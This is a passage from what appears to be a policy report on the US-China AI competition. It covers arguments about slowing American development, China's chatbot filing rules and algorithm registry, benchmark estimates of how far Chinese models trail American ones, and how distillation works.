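Critics of Johnson's version say that most proposed rules would barely affect the American lead. Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, guesses that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, as his essay estimates, a rule that uses up a fraction *f* of American computing power costs

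lost lead = (12 to 24 months) × log(1 / (1 − *f*)) / log(10).

| Share of computing power used up | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 to 3 days |
| 10% | about 2 to 5 weeks |
| 50% | about 4 to 7 months |

The estimate is rough, and it leaves out rules that make companies wait. A compulsory three-month review before training would delay training by up to three months, however little the review cost. Still, the estimate shows why a duty to publish a safety plan and a deliberate slowdown need separate arguments. Publishing a plan delays development by days, while a deliberate slowdown could use up the whole lead, which is the case Amodei's limit covers.

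In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the broader belief that countries become safer by removing rules. Abiri argues that deregulation will not deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation or national security that its supporters promise. As evidence that a lead would not last, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI harms security because it gives adversaries better tools for propaganda and biological weapons and may eventually produce systems that nobody controls.

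Defenders of the race can answer the first point by arguing that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because the leader could widen it before anyone caught up. And if leads vanish as quickly as Abiri says, the United States has less time for a slowdown, which supports Amodei's limit. The point about innovation is a strong objection to Johnson, but it has little bearing on pacing rules, which are meant to delay development.

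### Whether coming second would be so bad

Amodei and Bessent both assume that a Chinese lead would be disastrous. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, is against even a powerful country's own interest. In their view, racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leaves safety researchers too little time, and winning may not give the winner complete power over the loser. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, could bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

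A simplified calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Racing is worthwhile if

(increase in the chance of winning) × (value of winning instead of losing) > (increase in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe).

Suppose racing raised a country's chance of winning from 70% to 90% and the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 15%. Racing would then be worthwhile only if losing to the rival were more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Bessent, who said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, might believe losing is that bad, but someone who thinks the loser would remain an independent country with nuclear weapons would not.

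The argument is strongest against speeding up, which Amodei doesn't propose. He could accept all of it and still refuse to let China take the lead, because a country that stops racing must still decide how far to let its rival advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that the two countries can settle this through cooperation. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether they could reach an agreement and verify that it was kept.

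Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of the danger vague. A country could have the best model and still lack the factories, energy and engineers to turn it into military power. Amodei also warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet assumes that in Chinese hands it would obey the state. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could be dangerous. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to fall permanently behind might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects while they still could. If so, the longer lead that Anthropic wants, which would give the United States more time to slow down, would also give China more reason to take such steps.

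Another reply accepts the goal of staying ahead but disputes how to measure the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage over China in computing power for AI matters more than a research lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. The United States could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and later match China's speed with a fraction of its own computing power.

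Parrack also thinks a slowdown might delay American laboratories less than it seems to. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace could avoid some of those setbacks. More time would also help American laboratories protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could take over much of the lead at once. The case depends on export controls continuing to work. If China obtained many more chips during an American slowdown, the United States would have used up its lead in months and lost the advantage that was supposed to let it recover.

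### If China visibly tightened its rules

A strict Chinese rule on training would weaken Johnson's argument most directly, because American companies would be less likely to lose their lead while adapting to a new law. It would also relax Amodei's limit, because if the rule set Chinese developers back by six months, the United States could slow down by about six months more without falling behind. Anthropic's prediction about a neck-and-neck race would become less relevant for the same reason.

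These effects depend on what the rule covers and whether outsiders can check it. Stricter conditions for launching a chatbot would add little to the American lead. A limit on training would add more, but American officials would want to know whether it applied to military and secret projects. If they couldn't find out, they might assume it didn't.

Even if China slowed down, American companies would still compete for customers and investors. Trump could still dismiss the warnings about AI, and Sacks could still prefer voluntary measures. Bessent's argument could even become a case for going faster, since the United States would have a chance to make its lead permanent. Chinese rules also would not change Amodei's reasons for wanting more time, which come from the behaviour of American models.

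American politicians might also fail to notice Chinese regulation. When Johnson warned against hasty regulation, China already had binding national rules for chatbots and Congress had passed nothing comparable. A Chinese model that beats expectations makes headlines and moves markets within a day, but a new Chinese rule would probably have to lead to visibly weaker models, or fewer of them, before it had much influence on a vote in Congress.

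## Whether China's rules slow Chinese developers

A Chinese company must complete a government filing process before it can offer a chatbot to the public, a requirement with no equivalent in the United States. Filing takes time and money, so it probably delays some products. Whether it makes Chinese models less capable is much less clear, because the rules barely apply to research and internal use. The best-documented case of the Chinese government delaying a leading model involves a different policy, its effort to get developers to use Chinese chips.

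### From the 2017 plan to the rules on chatbots

Chinese AI policy has alternated between promotion and control. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) dates the first period of promotion from the State Council's 2017 plan to early 2020. Cities and provinces competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks, and regulators mostly left the companies alone. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, though the plan can't account for all of that rise because it only came out in July.

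A crackdown on technology companies followed, from 2020 to late 2022. Officials blocked the payments company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in the United States. Their main targets were the big internet platforms, but in the same years the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote its first AI rules. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and created the registry where companies now have to list their chatbots. Its rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. According to Singer and Sheehan, the leadership thought it could be strict because the economy had grown by 8.4% in 2021 and Chinese companies dominated facial recognition.

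ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, just as the economy was weakening. Growth dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. When the CAC proposed strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, Chinese scholars published suggestions for softening them, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed them second, after the CAC, which reflected its growing influence over AI policy. The government also postponed its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

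Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the strength of China's AI companies has made the leadership confident enough to tighten control, but the weak economy has discouraged it from doing so. China has tightened some rules, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content from September 2025. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has not rushed to write more binding rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and keeps its influence partly through documents from TC260, a technical standards committee.

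### How a chatbot gets through filing

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for any service, such as a chatbot, that has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define these terms. In practice, the terms cover every AI service open to the public in China, including foreign ones, according to Pi, Li and Singh's *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026).

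The company makes one filing for the algorithm, entirely online. It submits its business licence, the identity of the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a description of the product, including its number of monthly users and its protections for young people. It also assesses its own security using a CAC template. The template for generative AI focuses on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

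A separate filing for the model itself includes the company's rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The company also goes through several rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for these rounds, and they doubt that officials can fully check everything companies submit.

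The tests are mostly about content. In February 2024, TC260 published pass marks for them. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. A 2025 national standard is now the main benchmark for this filing.

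A company that passes gets a filing number, which some app stores require before listing a new app. A company without one may be unable to launch, or regulators may take down its service and fine it. After launch, a company has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed.

How long this takes is hard to establish. The 2022 algorithm rules give regulators 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, but the 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* cites two lawyers who consider this assessment notably stricter than the older ones for online services and say it takes considerable time.

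Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect. That gap of five and a half months is only a rough guide to the regulatory wait. Baidu was still improving the product, and regulators were still writing the rules for most of that time, whereas a company that files today at least knows what to submit.

### What regulators dropped from the April 2023 draft

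The April draft would have been much harder to obey than the final measures. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, so English readers can compare the two.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Scope includes research and development | Exempt unless the company offers a service to the mainland public |
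| Who must file | Every provider of generative AI to the public | Providers of services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
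| Forbidden output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must act promptly and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine, but officials can suspend the service |

The change to the rule on training data mattered most for capability. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains roughly 500 billion sentences. If one sentence in a million were false, the data would contain 500,000 false sentences. No developer could find them all, so none could have met the April standard if regulators had applied it literally. In July, regulators asked developers only to make an effort to improve the data.

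The July text may have changed less for research than the English translations suggest. In translation, the April text covers "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products to serve the public, which would have excluded pure research. The July text removed the doubt by explicitly exempting such research.

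A company would lose far more if officials suspended its chatbot than if they fined it. The largest fine in the draft was 100,000 yuan, less than $15,000.

### Research and internal use

Under the July measures, a Chinese laboratory can train a model and use it to write code or run experiments without filing anything. As worded, the measures also require no filing if the laboratory sells the model only to customers abroad. These exemptions cover the work that matters most for future capability, because AI systems increasingly help build the next generation of AI.

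Some rules do affect development. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Under the 2024 TC260 document, developers should also reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. These conditions reduce the data a company can use, but they don't apply to a company that never launches a public service.

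China also finalised ethics rules in 2023 that require reviews during research and development for certain AI applications, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. They are the clearest exception to the general freedom to do research. But none of these rules caps computing power or requires every developer of a large model to get permission before training it.

Training a model to avoid forbidden subjects also takes staff time and may make its answers less useful. This burden on developers has probably eased. Specialised CAC teams audited how models handled politically sensitive questions, and by 2025 the government seemed confident that developers could control their models' output. Singer and Sheehan suggest that regulators also relaxed because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan is less of a threat than a social media post that millions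 of people see.

The filing process mainly affects the launch, but officials have also controlled DeepSeek in ways that affect development itself. After R1 came out, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen its potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. The government also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such controls might slow research by cutting scientists off from foreign colleagues, or help DeepSeek keep its best people.

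### Why a late launch need not mean a slower developer

Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, in months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and filing each one takes three months. The public gets the models in months 3, 9, 15 and 21. Each model arrives three months late, but the company still finishes one every six months, so the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next.

The wait can still slow the next model if lost sales leave the company with less computing power. If they reduced it by 5%, the company would lose about 8 to 16 days, at Scott Alexander's rate of 12 to 24 months of progress for a tenfold difference in computing power.

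The 5% figure is invented, and a small start-up could lose much more. If it ran out of money while waiting, it would never build its next model. But this would affect the speed of the leading Chinese developers only if the start-up had been about to become one of them, or if they would have borrowed its ideas.

### What the registry can show

By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. Registrations were few in 2022 and surged from mid-2023, almost entirely because of generative AI. Services that use generative AI directly make up 67.3% of the entries, and systems that supply it to other businesses another 20%. Pi and colleagues compiled these figures from Word documents that the CAC publishes in batches, because it offers no searchable database.

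About 76% of the organisations have registered only one algorithm. The five with the most entries, Tencent (33), ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14), together account for less than 2% of the total.

These numbers show that registration hasn't kept small companies out altogether and that regulators have processed many applications. Singer and Sheehan's narrower count of generative AI services rose from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024. They read the increase as a sign that regulators have become more confident about controlling what models produce.

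But the registry's public entries give only basic facts, such as each algorithm's name, type and purpose. They don't include application dates, so nobody can use them to calculate waiting times. They also omit rejections and companies that gave up or never applied because they expected trouble. The registry could have grown just as fast even if the filing requirement had deterred developers from launching half of all potential chatbots.

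A count of algorithms is also a poor measure of technical progress. DeepSeek had only two entries in the registry. The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before R1 came out, so the company was familiar with the filing process before it became famous. The registry doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have released its models sooner without that process.

Subsidies make the registration totals harder to interpret. Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan, nearly $150,000, for each algorithm they register. That would mean little to Tencent but could pay for several months' work at a small company, so some companies may have registered algorithms for the money.

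### Zhang's case that the rules help

Zhang argues that recent Chinese AI laws give the public little protection and mainly help the industry. Many observers, by contrast, see the length of the filing requirements as evidence that these requirements hold back innovation.

The argument starts from the legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that laws can change behaviour without punishing anyone, for example by providing information. After the crackdown, investors had reason to fear that the government would turn on AI companies next. The July 2023 measures suggested that it wouldn't, because they promised "tolerant and cautious" supervision and encouraged innovation.

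Laws can also help cities and companies coordinate. The same measures call for shared computing resources and public platforms for training data. A city is more willing to pay for a computing centre if it expects companies to use it, and companies are more willing to plan around one if they expect the city to build it. A published national rule can give each side reason to expect the other to act.

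Zhang thinks the government has good reasons to be lenient. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict rules would hurt its own projects. Zhang also thinks leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but risks making regulators too slow to prevent a serious accident.

The change from the April draft to the July measures fits this account well, as do Shenzhen's subsidies. But the April draft itself caused some of the uncertainty. If regulators propose a strict rule and then withdraw most of it, companies are better off than they were under the proposal, but not necessarily better off than with no rule at all. Filing still takes time, even if the rest of the July text is encouraging.

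Regulation has also protected Chinese developers from foreign rivals. In February 2023 the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, Zhang notes, and Apple later removed more than a hundred similar apps from its Chinese store. This probably left more customers for Baidu and other Chinese companies, but the gain may have been small because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China anyway.

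Emmie Hine, a researcher writing for the think tank CEPA, agrees that regulators have given companies room to innovate. Hine argues that enforcement is patchy and that regulators have unofficially eased the licensing of chatbots, but that the government keeps its rules as a "hammer" to use against companies that challenge its control. The antitrust law it used in the crackdown had been in place since 2008. A company that remembers this might avoid risky products even when nobody is enforcing the rules, and outsiders couldn't detect that caution from fines, rejections or delays.

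### Whether the record shows a slowdown

Of China's regulatory actions, the crackdown is the most likely to have slowed AI developers. Zhang writes that its unpredictability deterred investment in consumer technology and discouraged new companies from entering the industry. This could have hurt AI later, since Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent pay for much of China's AI research. But the damage came from fines and investigations across the technology industry, so it is weak evidence of how algorithm registration affects developers. Strict COVID-19 lockdowns and, from October 2022, American export controls also hit Chinese companies in the same period.

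Chinese models improved quickly after regulators softened the generative AI rules, and their lag behind American models shrank from years to months. The timing suggests that the final rules were not a major obstacle. It doesn't show that softening the rules caused the improvement, because Chinese developers also had stockpiles of American chips and could learn from American models and research.

Investment did not follow the rules closely either. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, after almost two years of looser policy. Singer and Sheehan attribute the decline to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty, without separating their effects. By contrast, Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that the industry's sales rose 40% in 2025, to more than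 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion), but sales reflect the spread of AI more than its capability.

None of this is causal evidence on whether the AI rules slowed Chinese developers. Singer and Sheehan wrote a policy history, Zhang made a legal argument, and Pi and colleagues chose not to assess whether the registry works.

A better test would compare public chatbots with similar products for businesses, which can fall outside the 2023 measures. The effect on release dates would be roughly

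(change in delay for public products) − (change in delay for exempt products).

Suppose the average time between finishing a model and launching it rose from two months to five for public chatbots after August 2023, and from two to three for business products. The estimated regulatory delay would be two months, the difference between the two increases. But companies rarely reveal when they finish training, and many use the same model for both kinds of product. Even a good estimate would measure only how much the rules delayed launches. Researchers would need other data to tell whether the delay made the next model weaker.

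### Subsidies and state investment

The Chinese government spends heavily on AI, which may help developers more than its rules slow them down. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion, had invested in a set of projects by October 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A separate financing programme of 800 billion yuan covers AI, the wider digital economy and other fields. The fund is less than a third the size of the investment round OpenAI was seeking in September, so the effect of government spending on frontier training depends heavily on how much of the larger programme goes to model developers.

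Zhang cites research by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that government contracts were pivotal in the rise of Chinese facial recognition companies, largely because the contracts gave them access to the government's huge collections of data. Language model developers may benefit less, since images from police cameras are of little use for training a chatbot.

State policy also encourages many developers to compete. According to *China's AI Policies*, 15 Chinese organisations have published an original open-weight model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American organisations. More developers can try more ideas, but advanced chips are scarce in China. Each additional developer leaves fewer chips for the strongest developers, which could slow progress on the largest models.

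Much of the Chinese state's recent effort has gone into using AI. State-owned companies and local governments have rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, partly to show that they are carrying out national policy. Hospitals and factories may benefit, and developers may gain customers, but this adoption affects the development of new models only indirectly.

### Pressure to use Chinese chips

Beijing wants its AI industry to depend less on Nvidia. The 2023 measures encourage developers to adopt "safe and reliable" chips, which in Chinese policy usually means chips from domestic suppliers. The measures don't require this, but a company that relies on the government's goodwill may feel obliged to comply.

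DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to R1, is the best-known model that Chinese policy may have delayed. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan wrote that a shortage of high-end chips, which they linked to American export controls, might delay it. A month later the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's release. The training ran into persistent technical problems, the newspaper said, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. It reported that these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May.

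If that account is right, a Chinese policy delayed one of the country's most important models by months. That is stronger evidence of a slowdown than anything known about filing. But the cause was industrial policy, so changing the rules on chatbots would have made no difference. American policy also contributed, because Beijing would have less reason to promote Huawei's chips if Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's.

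The policy could still speed up Chinese AI in the long run. Developers who struggle with Huawei's chips help find flaws in them, and their orders fund better chips. Meituan has already trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. But switching to unfamiliar hardware is likely to delay any single model.

### What a national AI law could change

China still has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on one. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's report on the announcement mentions no draft text or deadline. In October 2025, officials added one general article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article supports research and the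 supply of data and computing power, and calls for stronger safety oversight.

Until legislators pass a law, the courts are settling some of the open questions. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to decide AI disputes under existing law (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Unless a statute says otherwise, a developer is liable only if it was at fault. When a chatbot produces a defamatory statement by itself, its provider is liable if it receives proper notice and fails to act in time. Developers can generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused or the use would greatly affect that person's rights.

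These rules are fairly lenient toward developers. A company can launch a chatbot and correct mistakes when people complain, whereas liability for every false sentence might delay the launch for months. However, People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the court may hold a company liable for ignoring an obvious violation, even if the company received no notice of it. The court also left open whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use. A strict ruling could restrict training data more than anything in the 2023 measures.

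The new law could simply combine existing rules, in which case developers would hardly notice it. The planning agency's prominent role makes a severe law less likely, because the agency's job is to promote growth. The promised life-cycle standards could change more, because a life cycle includes training. Even voluntary standards can have force. The CAC already treats the 2025 standard as the benchmark for filing, and it could do the same with a standard on training.

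A binding limit on training would be a new kind of rule for China. Chinese regulators have started to warn about loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, which makes such a limit easier to imagine. One possible form is a threshold for computing power. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that use more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, as Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, explain. A common estimate of a model's training computation is

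*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the European threshold. A Chinese limit at the same level would have missed the model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough. Regulators would need a lower threshold, or tests of what a model can do, to catch efficient developers.

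Requiring a permit before training would slow developers more than requiring them to file before launch does. A company that finishes a model every six months completes four in two years, even if each then waits three months for approval. If it has to wait three months before starting each model, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, it finishes one every nine months, or two in two years. In practice it could use part of the wait to test ideas on smaller models or prepare data, so the slowdown would depend on how much of this work the permit rule allowed.

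## How far Chinese models trail, and how much they owe to American ones

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to eight months. They differ mostly because they rely on different tests, and the lag tends to look longer when evaluators include tests that developers can't see in advance. The causes of the lag are harder to measure, but a shortage of advanced chips explains it better than Chinese regulation does. Chinese developers would probably be further behind if they couldn't learn from American models.

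### The lag in months

Epoch AI bases its estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

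Epoch's four-month figure for 2026 compares open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so it is also a rough guide to the Chinese lag. Epoch used a more generous method for this figure than for its earlier seven-month one, so the drop doesn't show that China gained three months. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Epoch found that the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score. The average difference in scores was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

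The US government's evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school examinations, where a statistician estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)),

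where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *δ*ⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public.

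| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

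Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train it on the answers by accident. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimates of the gap may be too low. But the use of private tests doesn't explain all the results in the table, since V4 Pro also did badly on public hacking challenges. Some of the public tests are too easy to separate the best models. When one model scores 100% and another 97%, the test can't show whether the first could solve much harder problems.

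Two months later the lag was shorter. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. That puts the lag at about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. But GLM-5.2 still trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on PortBench, 42% to 61%.

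### Why some measures show almost no gap

Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the leaderboard scores behind this conclusion. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%.

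The leaderboard ranks models by showing people two answers to the same question and having them vote for the one they prefer. A model's score rises when its answer wins. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means that voters would choose the American answer about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

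Preference votes show which answers people like, partly for their clarity and attractiveness. They are a weaker test of difficult work, because two models can both answer an everyday question well even if only one could find a subtle flaw in a large program.

The newest figures come from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models trailed by an average of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, with gaps of 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, who leads an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, estimates the gap at two to three months.

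Chinese models improved quickly on the tests Bloomberg follows, but converting a 3% gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests rise. The gap also varies by test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 3% below GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 44% below it on PortBench.

These measures also leave out models that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave access only to selected partners. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than public comparisons show. It would be shorter if Chinese companies were the ones holding back stronger models, but they have less reason to wait because they are trying to win customers from the leaders.

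### How good Kimi K3 is

Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement about the gap. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as almost erased. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline and cited a report by Ryan Fedasiuk titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

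In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of the ECI. Tests of agents and short programming tasks, both strengths of K3, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI gives harder tests more influence, and K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

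Moonshot published 35 results of its own, and K3 beat Fable 5 in 12 of them. The 35 included no serious mathematics test and nothing on cybersecurity, biology or very long texts. They support the claim that K3 was about as good at programming as the American models then on sale, but they can't show that it had caught up overall.

British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3's cybersecurity skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had K3 try to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% but significantly below the best American models.

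The evaluators also asked K3 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two American models had completed it six and seven times.

These tests covered only cybersecurity, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. The evaluators also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the tests measured what those models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would get. Capability is the right basis for judging who leads. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interprets the results as a lag of about six months in cybersecurity, and puts China's overall lag at six to eight months in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

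The cyber gap nevertheless narrowed during 2026. UK AISI, which tests specific hacking skills separately from long attacks on simulated networks, found that the best open-weight models had moved closer to closed ones since 2025 (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

| Model and test | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, ECI, average for 2023–2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
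| GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Excluding Artificial Analysis, which favours the kinds of tasks Chinese developers focus on, most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months. The AI Futures Project gives the same range for the American lead.

The time needed to catch up appears to be longer. scaling01 extends the trend in Chinese ECI scores and estimates that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Catching up might take even longer if American developers stopped, because the past trend includes whatever Chinese developers learned from American models as they improved.

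### How distillation works

In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model, as Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate. In the original method, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" a 90% chance, "Lyon" 4% and "London" 1%, the student learns from all three numbers. Doing this properly requires access to the teacher's internal results.

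A company that pays for access to a rival's model usually gets only text. It can still send the model thousands or millions of questions, throw out the bad answers and train its own model to predict the good ones. For an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | question, earlier tokens),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher chose. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A developer can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, and then train its model to produce answers that get higher grades.

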